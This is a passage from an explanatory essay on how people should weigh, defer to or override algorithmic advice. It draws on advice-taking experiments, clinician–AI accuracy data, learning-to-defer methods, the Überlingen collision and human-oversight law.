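Weighing has its own risk, because the manager has to know roughly how much weight to give the program. If the program is twice as accurate as she is and their errors are unrelated, a mixture beats the program alone only when the program's weight is between 0.6 and 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the weight has to be between 0.75 and 1. If her typical error were only 10% larger than the program's and the errors were unrelated, any weight from about 0.1 to 1 would work. The manager is therefore more likely to choose a bad weight when the program is much more accurate than she is.

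Weighing the advice also changes the forecast more often than it changes the decision. Four staff can serve 320 customers. If the program forecasts 300 and its forecast has a weight of 0.8, the manager would have to expect more than 400 customers herself before the weighted average was high enough to need a fifth person. On most Saturdays, a manager who weighs the advice well will roster the same people as one who simply follows it.

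### Counting the same evidence twice

The correlation is the hardest of these quantities for a person to judge. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study it in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* through the overlap between what the human and the machine know. They measure a machine's usefulness to a person by its marginal value, which is the loss she could avoid with both sources of information minus the loss she could avoid with only her own.

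This can be much larger than the machine's value alone. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that a doctor treats only when she is confident enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one patient in 100 has the disease and the doctor treats when the chance exceeds 50%. She notices a sign that is 20 times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, which raises the chance to about 17%. The machine finds a separate sign of the same strength in records she has not read. Neither finding alone would justify treatment, but together they raise the chance to about 80%.

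Now suppose the machine's finding comes from the same sign she noticed. The chance is still 17%, but a doctor who treats the two findings as independent will arrive at 80% and treat a patient who is probably healthy. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, a person who makes it still gains from the machine when overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, a weak machine makes her decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, she should decide alone if the machine is weak and leave the decision to it if it is strong. As machines improve, the machine alone eventually does best at every level of overlap, but only because the model assumes people never learn to use the advice better.

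Radiologists seem to make the same mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. They found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. They conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

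### How people weigh advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured the weight people give to advice by asking 30 students to date 15 historical events, then showing them another student's estimate for each and letting them revise their own. The weight is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the gap between the advice and her first answer. Suppose a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. If she changes her answer to 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years, which gives the advice a weight of 0.27.

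The students in the experiment also gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so equal weights would have been reasonable, and Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight averaged 0.44. Even so, the students' average error fell from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it only slightly further. The formula shows why, since a weight of 0.27 between equals with unrelated errors already lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.61, and the best possible figure is 0.5. The same weight loses much more accuracy when the adviser is a machine with half the person's typical error. It then lowers the variance from 4 to 2.2, while simply following the machine would lower it to 1.

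Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this habit egocentric discounting. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. *Context of advice* reports a finding that fits this explanation, that people combine estimates well when none of the estimates is their own. The better-informed students in Yaniv's experiment gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the others, which also fits. In a second experiment with 48 people, the better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimates and 0.17 to advice far from them. If people treat machines the same way, they will discount the advice most when it disagrees with them most, which is when it could change their decision.

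Yaniv's advisers were other students, and people may respond differently to software. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) found that lay people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. But people can prefer a machine to a human adviser and still give its advice too little weight. Yaniv cites a 1995 experiment in which people combined their own forecasts with statistical ones and gave their own about twice the weight.

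Even a correct average weight would not be enough, because the weight should change with what the person knows. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm, and sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to combine their own prediction with the algorithm's using a constant weight, whether or not they had such information, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the shop, a manager with a fixed weight of 0.8 who expects 50 customers because of the street closure would plan for 250. On an ordinary Saturday, when she knows nothing special, she would still adjust the forecast.

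In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used but not how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop mixing their own prediction with the algorithm's and instead to keep the algorithm's, adjusting it only for their private information. Error fell by 34%. This is a problem for anyone who recommends weighing as a practical method. The total evidence view does not call for constant weights, but people did better with a rule much closer to the narrow version of preemption.

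### When combining beats both

When a manager and a program disagree on a yes-or-no question, their answers can't be averaged. If she weights each by its overall accuracy, she will always side with the more accurate one. To do better than the more accurate of the two, she has to judge the particular case.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider a person who never departs from an answer that she and the machine share. They find that her final decisions are more accurate than both her own first answers and the machine's if and only if she is right more than half the time when she keeps her answer against the machine's, and the machine is right more than half the time when she switches to its answer. If the machine is more accurate than she is overall, meeting the first condition is enough. For example, a manager who is right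 in 14 of 38 disagreements with her program, and overrides it at random, is right in 37% of her overrides. To do better than the program, she has to choose her overrides well enough to be right in more than 50% of them.

Campagner and colleagues then examined seven sets of decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and made a final decision. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

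| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right when they kept their answer against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
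| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the last three tasks, clinicians with AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three the clinicians were already slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the clinicians improved with its help but did not catch up with it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but from their counts the clinicians seem to have corrected it too freely, as egocentric discounting would lead us to expect. In those four tasks, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements and were wrong more often than right when they did.

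Seven data sets is a small sample. The AI was simulated in five of them, and the spinal study, which shows the largest gain, used only 12 images. But the results fit the formula. Weighing the advice works better than following it when the person is about as accurate as the machine, or when she has information it lacks and can tell which cases that information affects. When the machine is clearly better and she cannot say what it has missed, she should follow it. In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate, clinicians would have gained between one and five percentage points by following it.

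## The case for deferring by default and checking that the advice applies

When the clinicians overruled a more accurate AI, they were wrong more often than right. But a manager who has read the notice about the street closure would be foolish to roster staff for the 300 customers the machine forecast. A policy of deferring by default would allow her to override the forecast, while ruling out most of the clinicians' overrides.

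Under this policy, the manager accepts the program's estimate of how many customers will come on a Saturday like those in its records. She still judges whether she needs that estimate, whether this Saturday resembles the others, and whether the recommended roster serves her aims. If she finds no problem, she rosters four people.

Her own forecast plays no part in this. Suppose she has a feeling that 340 people will come but cannot say why. Deferring is a little less accurate than combining the two forecasts in the best proportion. But she does not have to work out how much weight her feeling deserves, which Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found people tend to do badly.

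### Lange's four conditions

In Lange's explicit version of this policy, a user who has recognised a system as an authority should defer to it unless at least one of four conditions holds.

One condition is a **domain mismatch**, where the claim lies outside the system's validated domain. If the supplier tested the program on town-centre shops, its record is weak evidence of how well it will work for a branch at an airport. The mismatch removes a reason to defer to the program, but it doesn't give the manager a reason to override it. The program may still be the better of two untested advisers, as in Bishop and Trout's example of a Canadian risk score in India.

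She should also hold back if she has **evidence of unreliability**, by which Lange means systematic bias or recurring errors. A few memorable mistakes are not enough. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people predicted the success of MBA students. Participants had seen an algorithm's practice answers, which were generally far better than their own, but they mostly chose not to use it and earned less as a result. The experimenters suggested that people had paid more attention to the algorithm's apparently stupid mistakes than to their own more regular ones.

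A **conflicting authority** is a comparably reliable person or system that disagrees. Suppose two programs each get 85% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about three-quarters of the questions and be right on 97% of those. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, but the user cannot tell which from their records. This condition therefore directs the user to the questions where her own attention is most useful. But if both programs learned from the same data, they will often make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

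The remaining condition is **novel evidence**, meaning reasons the system plausibly did not consider, such as the notice on the lamp post. Lange suggests that the user can either give the system the new fact and ask again, or weigh her own reasoning against its answer. Asking again seems better if the system can use the fact. The manager knows the street will be closed, but she may be bad at predicting how many customers will come anyway.

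Lange calls his position a total evidence view, but "default deference" is more accurate, since his rule weighs the user's own reasons only in exceptional cases. When none of the four conditions holds, she defers, and her own reasons, such as her feeling that 340 people will come, make no difference to what she believes, just as under preemption.

Lange limits this deference to systems with sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some means for users to notice when one of the conditions holds. He thinks few current systems will easily meet these requirements, although narrow medical-imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical validation. A manager whose supplier publishes no error rates has no record of accuracy to rely on, so she first has to find out whether the program is better than she is.

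### Which doubts about an adviser count

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, support a similar policy with a different argument. They defend the limited version of preemption that Hexsel builds on, and argue that learning what an authority believes gives a layperson reason to think the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she can.

Philosophers call such a reason an undercutting defeater. It shows that the grounds for a belief do not support it, without showing that the belief is false. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of a man who sees widgets that look red and is then told by a colleague that a red light is shining on them. Looking again will not help him, however red they seem. But if someone else tells him that the colleague was lying, he can trust his eyes again. Doubts about the source can therefore defeat preemption, as long as they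 do not rest on the evidence that the source has already undercut.

For Grundmann, an expert's verdict replaces a layperson's reasons only if she has no reason to think any of the following:

- that she has evidence the expert lacks;
- that the verdict rests on matters outside the expert's field;
- that the same evidence could support several equally rational answers.

This leaves room for Lange's novel evidence and for most domain mismatches. Grundmann also lets a layperson reject one expert's view because most other experts disagree. The two philosophers differ more over what can show that an adviser is unreliable. Lange does not say where the evidence has to come from. Under Grundmann's rule, the manager cannot use the program's repeated disagreement with her as evidence that it is unreliable, but she can use a comparison of its past forecasts with actual attendance.

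She also cannot reject a forecast merely because it seems absurd. Grundmann's example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is hidden behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host opens another that does not hide the car, then offers a switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds, but about 85% of people stay with their first choice because the odds seem equal. Someone who rejected every expert claim that seemed obviously false would reject the correct claim that switching is better.

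Laypeople can still reject some absurd verdicts without expertise in the field. Suppose five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and the one who is good at arithmetic says each owes €450. Anyone can reject this, because a share cannot be larger than the whole. Similarly, a manager can reject a program's advice to put 40 people on three tills.

Grundmann accepts an awkward consequence of the rule. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can normally reject the advice because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. In an isolated community with no other source of medical knowledge, she would not have this reason and could rationally believe the doctor. Grundmann allows that the high stakes might require her to seek a second opinion.

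This consequence seems easier to avoid with software, because we can keep a record of its faults. Suppose one output in 1,000 comes from a fault such as a misplaced decimal point, half of those outputs look absurd, and one output in 10,000 is correct but looks absurd. Then five out of six absurd outputs come from faults. An absurd output is then a good reason to check the input, and that reason is based on the program's record rather than the user's opinion about the answer.

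### Broken-leg cases and false alarms

Meehl's cinema-goer with the broken leg is the classic example of novel evidence. According to Recht, Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing such exceptions. In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he argued that we usually have to use our heads because no formula exists. When one does exist and we disagree with it, he thought we should very seldom overrule it unless the reason is as clear as a broken leg.

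People find too many exceptions to machine advice, seeing "broken legs everywhere", as Behavioral Scientist puts it. Its example is freestyle chess, in which players could consult several programs during a game. A pair of American amateurs won the first tournament, in 2005. The best players overruled their machines only a handful of times a game, while some grandmasters did badly because overconfidence made them do it too often. This evidence is old, and even then the gap between the best teams and the best programs was closing or had closed.

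Meehl proposed tracking how often clinicians were right when they said a case was an exception. A clinician only has to commit to a prediction before anyone knows the outcome, without having to explain how she noticed the exception.

For yes-or-no decisions, we can work out how many false alarms a person can raise before overriding the machine does more harm than good. Suppose a machine advises on 1,000 decisions. It is right in 85% of the 980 ordinary cases and wrong in all 20 exceptional ones. Overriding it in an exceptional case gains one correct decision. A false alarm means overriding it in an ordinary case. If that case is chosen at random, the override loses a correct decision 85% of the time and gains one 15% of the time, for an average loss of 0.7 correct decisions.

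A person who overrides the machine in all 20 exceptional cases and 10 ordinary ones gains 20 − (0.7 × 10) = 13 correct decisions. If she overrides it in 80 ordinary cases instead of 10, she loses 36, since 20 − (0.7 × 80) = −36. She breaks even at about 28 false alarms (20/0.7), which is less than 3% of the ordinary cases. With more than that, she does worse than the machine even though she catches every exceptional case.

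In general, if she catches *k* exceptions and raises *f* false alarms, and the machine is right in a share *a* of ordinary cases, her net gain is *k* − (2*a* − 1)*f*. As the machine improves or she misses more exceptions, fewer false alarms are enough to cancel her gain.

| Machine's accuracy in ordinary cases | False alarms at break-even if she catches all 20 exceptions | False alarms at break-even if she catches 10 |
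|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 25 |
| 85% | about 28 | about 14 |
| 95% | about 22 | about 11 |

At break-even, she is right in exactly half of her overrides, counting as right the false alarms in which the machine happened to be wrong. This agrees with the condition Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi found for beating the machine. It also makes the test easier to use, because she can count how often her overrides were right without deciding afterwards which cases were exceptional.

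Even this count needs many overrides before it is informative. Someone whose overrides were no better than coin tosses would still get at least 29 out of 48 right about one time in ten. A chain of shops could learn faster by recording the reason for each override and combining the results across branches, for example by tallying every override made because of a street closure. If closures turned out to be a reliable reason, the supplier could add them to the program, and managers would no longer need to treat them as exceptions. A vague reason such as "this Saturday feels different" would be much less useful to the chain.

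### What a score cannot settle

Before people can score an override, they have to agree on what counts as a correct decision, which requires agreeing on the target. The healthcare algorithm studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem. It predicted spending, but US health systems used it to find patients with complex needs who might benefit from extra care. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on their doctors' input.

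The program predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so less was spent on their care than on that of equally ill White patients. At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the program automatically identified, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

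A doctor who applied Lange's four conditions to the score as a prediction of cost might have found nothing wrong. The program was built for this kind of patient, its spending predictions showed no racial bias, and the doctor probably knew nothing special about a patient's future bills. The conditions concern whether a claim is true, and the claim about cost was roughly true. A user who defers by default therefore also needs to check whether the claim answers the question they have to decide.

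Tracking how often doctors were right to override the program would not have exposed the problem if the hospital had also judged the overrides by cost. Suppose a doctor adds 50 patients whom the program left out. Forty turn out to be sicker than the typical enrolled patient, but only ten cost more. If the hospital scores her overrides by cost, it will conclude that she was right 20% of the time and should stop, when it should listen to her because she was right about illness 80% of the time.

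Records can help once someone has proposed a better outcome. The program's maker confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a replacement target. Chicago Booth reports that a version combining predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* later used the same problem to test a method for comparing possible targets, and reports that the method could find the least biased one using data on only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* used the case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a program selects. However, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original findings come from only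 one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

None of this work can settle whether a hospital should spend its money on the sickest patients or on those whose bills it could reduce most. If a hospital wants only to save money, cost may even be the right target, and anyone who objects to using it is then objecting to the hospital's aim.

Agrawal and colleagues describe this division between prediction and judgment formally. A person chooses an action *x*, whose payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) depends on an unknown state of the world *θ*. After receiving a prediction *s*, she should choose the action with the highest expected payoff,

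Σ<sub>θ</sub> *P*(*θ* | *s*) *u*(*x*, *θ*).

A machine can improve the probabilities, *P*(*θ* | *s*). Agrawal and colleagues treat working out the payoffs as a task that takes effort and that only people can do, whereas standard decision theory assumes they are known.

Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank is certain whether the payment is genuine, the decision is easy. Otherwise, it has to know how much each mistake would cost. If refusing a genuine payment costs *c* and approving a fraudulent one costs *d*, the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud is above *c*/(*c* + *d*). If a refusal costs £5 in annoyance and a fraud costs £200, it should refuse any payment with more than about a 2.4% chance of fraud. If a refusal costs £50 because good customers leave, the threshold rises to 20%, so the bank should approve a payment with a 5% chance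 of fraud that it would have refused at the lower threshold.

Counting correct decisions hides this choice, because it treats both mistakes as equally bad. A clerk who refuses payments with a 5% chance of fraud is wrong 19 times out of 20. But if refusing a genuine payment costs £5 in annoyance and allowing a fraudulent one costs £200, each refusal prevents an average fraud loss of £10 and costs an average of £4.75. The break-even test for overrides also treats both mistakes as equally bad. If missing an exception were five times as bad as an ordinary mistake, a person who caught all 20 exceptions would break even at about 143 false alarms instead of 28. Her record can show how often she catches an exception, but someone has to decide how much worse missing one is than making an ordinary mistake.

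### Can the person judge relevance?

Someone who needs advice may lack the expertise to tell when it does not apply. A patient, for example, may not know which groups a symptom checker was tested on. Grundmann cites work by Justin Kruger and David Dunning suggesting that people with little competence have trouble recognising this, which makes them too ready to dismiss opposing views.

This is a serious problem for some checks but not all. Grundmann defines a field of expertise by its methods as well as its subject. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson, but once it appears in the night sky, she is no better at seeing it. Similarly, the manager does not need to be good at forecasting to read a notice or to know that one person must stand by the goods lift. Lange also expects looking for exceptions to keep experts in practice, but he gives no evidence for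 this.

Checking the target is harder. A doctor who saw one patient with a low score could not have discovered that the program underestimated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern by comparing scores with illness across many patients. *AI health literacy* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment instead of good health. The best solution is to divide the work. Whoever chooses the program should check its target against data before the program is used, and again whenever the program or its purpose changes. The person who receives the advice can then concentrate on what is unusual about the case.

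People may also use exceptions to bring back the biases that a fixed rule was supposed to remove. A caseworker who feels that a family is chaotic can present that feeling as evidence the machine didn't have. Burgess thought his parole tally could be fairer and less political than the people who used it, but every override returns some discretion to those people.

Scoring overrides separately for each group would expose some of the bias in them. Suppose a caseworker is right in 60% of her overrides for families from one neighbourhood and in 40% of the same number of overrides for families from another. Her overall record of 50% looks harmless, but she should stop overriding the machine for the second neighbourhood. The test fails if the outcome used for scoring is itself biased. For example, a hospital that scored doctors by cost would favour those who left out sick patients whose care had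 cost little. Forbidding overrides would not solve this, since the machine would repeat the bias every time.

Another objection is that machines may become better than people at judging relevance. A program with access to the council's website could detect the street closure before the manager heard about it. Lange suggests that users give the system new evidence and ask again, which already leaves part of the check to the machine. Behavioral Scientist, following the economist Tyler Cowen, describes a progression in which machines first benefit from human help, then need it only occasionally, and finally do better without it.

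If a program's warnings about unusual Saturdays are right more often than the manager's, I think defenders of default deference should accept that the argument for following the better record applies to these judgments about the case too. She should still pass on facts that only she has seen, but she has no reason to keep the check for herself merely because she used to be better at it.

Machines may also get better at detecting the wrong target, but in the tests that Zhang and Coston ran in August 2026, language models seldom corrected for a mismatch unless the request described how the decision affected the outcome. A second machine could review the first one's target, but someone would still have to check the target and validated domain of the second machine's advice.

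Aims are different, because a person partly determines whether a prediction about her aims is correct. Agrawal and colleagues thought in 2019 that machines had no way to work out people's payoffs beyond simple experiments in closed settings. A program might now make a good guess from the manager's old rosters that she would pay £100 to keep a Saturday shift stable. But if she considers it carefully and says stability is worth £200 to her, the program is wrong about what she wants. Grundmann makes a similar allowance for pain. A doctor with a brain scan cannot overrule a patient who says she is in pain, because the patient knows about it in a way the doctor cannot.

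The comparison with pain has limits. People are often unsure what they want until they see the downsides, and a program could help the manager by showing her how many people resign after their shifts change. She also knows only her own aims in this way, so if the £200 would come out of the owner's profits, she can't tell by introspection whether she may spend it.

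## The case for settling in advance who decides and who answers for it

Under default deference, the manager checks every roster before she adopts it. The fourth answer replaces most of those checks with an agreement that she and the shop's owner make in advance. Its supporters doubt that a person reviewing advice case by case will catch the cases that matter. They also worry that having a reviewer makes a poor system look safe.

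### Why the power to override may protect nobody

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

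An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the machine produces. Real discretion is better than a signature, but Green cites many studies in which people could not tell good algorithmic advice from bad and usually made the advice worse when they changed it. For example, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. None of the seven texts that require meaningful involvement defines the term. The texts suggest that reviewers should understand the system, but in the studies Green cites, explanations did not help people use predictions better.

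Green thinks we should expect this. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. That is harder than making the prediction themselves. But he also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare workers overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Weak human oversight does more harm when people trust it. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight make faulty systems easier to adopt and defend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to consult scores that may never change a sentence, and if they may change one, the court's concerns about accuracy and due process remain.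 Austria's public employment service had a similar problem. It praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a second opinion for staff to review.

Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is good advice for the healthcare algorithm that predicted spending, because every doctor who used it faced the same fault and only a redesign could remove it. The advice is less useful for a street closure, since nobody can redesign the program before Saturday.

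Green would instead make agencies justify an algorithm before any official uses it. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, an agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on open and rigorous tests and on what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
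|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wanted staff to oversee the algorithm, it would first have to show by experiment that they can. It would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

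Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the algorithm, so where evidence is missing in the two mixed cases, people decide alone by default, although their unaided judgment may also be untested. Grove and Meehl found that fixed rules were seldom worse than experts, so this default could make decisions less accurate until the experiments are done. Green also admits that public participation in such decisions is an open challenge, and a city council might overrate a poor algorithm as easily as a judge does. But unlike a judge, who sees one case at a time, an agency can examine thousands together before it adopts a system.

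### Sending each case to whoever is likely to do better

Green's table assigns whole kinds of decision to people or machines. Computer scientists have developed a finer-grained method, called learning to defer, in which a system decides some cases itself and defers to a person on the others.

The rule is to give each case to the machine or the person, whichever has the lower expected loss. Let *a* be the chance that the machine is right, *b* the chance that the person is right, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the person's time. The machine's expected loss is (1 − *a*)*L*, and the person's is (1 − *b*)*L* + *c*. If her time costs nothing, she should decide whenever she is at least as likely to be right as the machine.

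Nobody knows *a* and *b* for a new case, so the system has to estimate them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a simple way to do this:

1. Train a model on past cases to answer the question and to estimate the chance that its answer is right.
2. Train a second model on people's past decisions to estimate the chance that a person would be right about the case.
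3. Compare the two estimates and assign the case.

Suppose a chain of shops has records of 1,000 Saturdays on which a branch needed either four or five staff. A wrong roster counts as a loss of 1 and a manager's time as 0.1. Real models would estimate each Saturday separately, but three groups are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Kind of Saturday | Number | Program right | Managers right | Program's expected loss | Managers' expected loss | Who decides |
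|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Program |
| School holiday | 200 | 70% | 75% | 0.30 | 0.35 | Program |
| Local event | 100 | 55% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.25 | Manager |

The program alone would get 825 rosters right, and the managers alone 795. Under the rule they get 855 right between them, although managers decide on only 100 Saturdays. In the school holidays, managers would get ten more rosters right than the program, but their time would cost as much as 20 wrong rosters. Nobody reviews the 900 rosters that the program decides, so nobody can override a correct one by mistake.

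If the council has closed the street but the closure is not in the records, the program treats the Saturday as ordinary and decides, and nobody can step in. Mozannar and Sontag recognise that a person may have information the machine lacks, and that it is hard for the machine to know when to defer without seeing that information. The system can learn from the records that managers are good at local events, but it cannot detect an event that nobody has recorded. To benefit from the notice on the lamp post, the chain would have to let managers claim a Saturday for themselves, which would bring back part of the case-by-case check.

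Training the two models separately can also make the machine less useful. Mozannar and Sontag imagine a majority group that people classify perfectly and a minority group that they do not. The machine should then specialise in the minority and leave the majority to people. But a model trained without regard to how well people classify each group will be fitted to both, and a simple model may then fit neither well.

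Their solution is to train one model for which "pass this to a person" is an extra possible answer. Let *p*<sub>y</sub> be the weight the model gives to the correct answer in a past case and *p*<sub>d</sub> the weight it gives to deferring. Its loss on that case is

−log *p*<sub>y</sub> − *I* log *p*<sub>d</sub>,

where *I* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. The first term is small when the model favours the correct answer. The second makes it favour deferring, but only in cases like those that people got right.

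At the best solution, each option's weight is proportional to its chance of being right. On a Saturday with a local event, the two rosters have chances of 55% and 45%, and the manager has 85%. Dividing each by their sum, 1.85, gives weights of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.46. The manager's weight is the largest, so the system defers to the manager. On an ordinary Saturday the weights are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44, so the program decides. Accounting for the manager's time would require another term.

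Both methods rely on an estimate of how often people are right, and they work badly if that rate changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most work in the field assumes the rate is constant. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In the shop example, managers should stop deciding about local events if their accuracy falls below 65%, but a rule based on old records would keep assigning them those Saturdays. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds that people's availability varies.

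Mou and colleagues propose giving the system a running record of whether the person's recent decisions were right. In tests with simulated experts, this consistently did better than the standard method. However, the system can measure a person's accuracy only on cases it has sent her, and only after someone has established the correct answer. If the system handled ordinary Saturdays itself, the chain would not find out whether its managers had become good at them.

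The machine's estimate of its own accuracy can also be wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a rule that chose between the AI's answer and the person's based on the gap in probability between the AI's top two answers. On one task, this rule gave the highest accuracy of the arrangements compared. But the researchers treat it only as a benchmark, because they applied it to answers participants had already given. They also warn that a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

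An organisation that cannot estimate accuracy case by case could set one policy for a whole class of cases. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) recommends hiding the machine's advice when the machine is weak, showing it when it would improve people's decisions, and automating the decision once the machine is strong enough. In Amin and colleagues' model, a machine that has nearly the same information as the person should take over as soon as it is better than she is. If their information overlaps less, the machine has to be better by some margin, because she still contributes something.

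The owner can also let the program decide within limits. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes a petrol station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager believes the price cannot exceed $5.00 because a nearby rival charges $4.80. The station charges the lower of the software's price and her cap. Chen and colleagues show that such a cap usually adds nothing if the software keeps getting closer to the best price as it gathers data. It can help if the software lacks the rival's prices, assumes the wrong relation between price and demand, or learns from faulty records. In the shop, a cap of eight staff would almost never change a sensible roster, but it would stop a misplaced decimal point from bringing in 40 people.

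### Why pilots follow the collision-avoidance system

Aviation has settled one conflict between human and machine advice in advance. Airliners carry a system (TCAS or ACAS) that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The systems on two converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an advisory to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the official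 rules and manuals on such advisories were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The international procedures and the European rules of the air now require pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre.

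The pilot can still use some judgment, but only about one stated exception. Thinking that she can see the other aircraft and knows better does not justify manoeuvring against the advisory. The international procedures warn that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

The rule can be this strict because each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. If each crew independently ignored one advisory in ten, at least one would do so in 19% of encounters. Pilots also have only seconds to act, and the system is designed to avoid a collision, which is also their aim at that moment. A shop manager has days to think, and her override does not make another branch's roster dangerous. Überlingen is therefore a good argument for strict rules where delay or inconsistency is dangerous, but a weaker argument for strict rules about rosters.

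### What the law requires of the person

Lawmakers still rely heavily on individual overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

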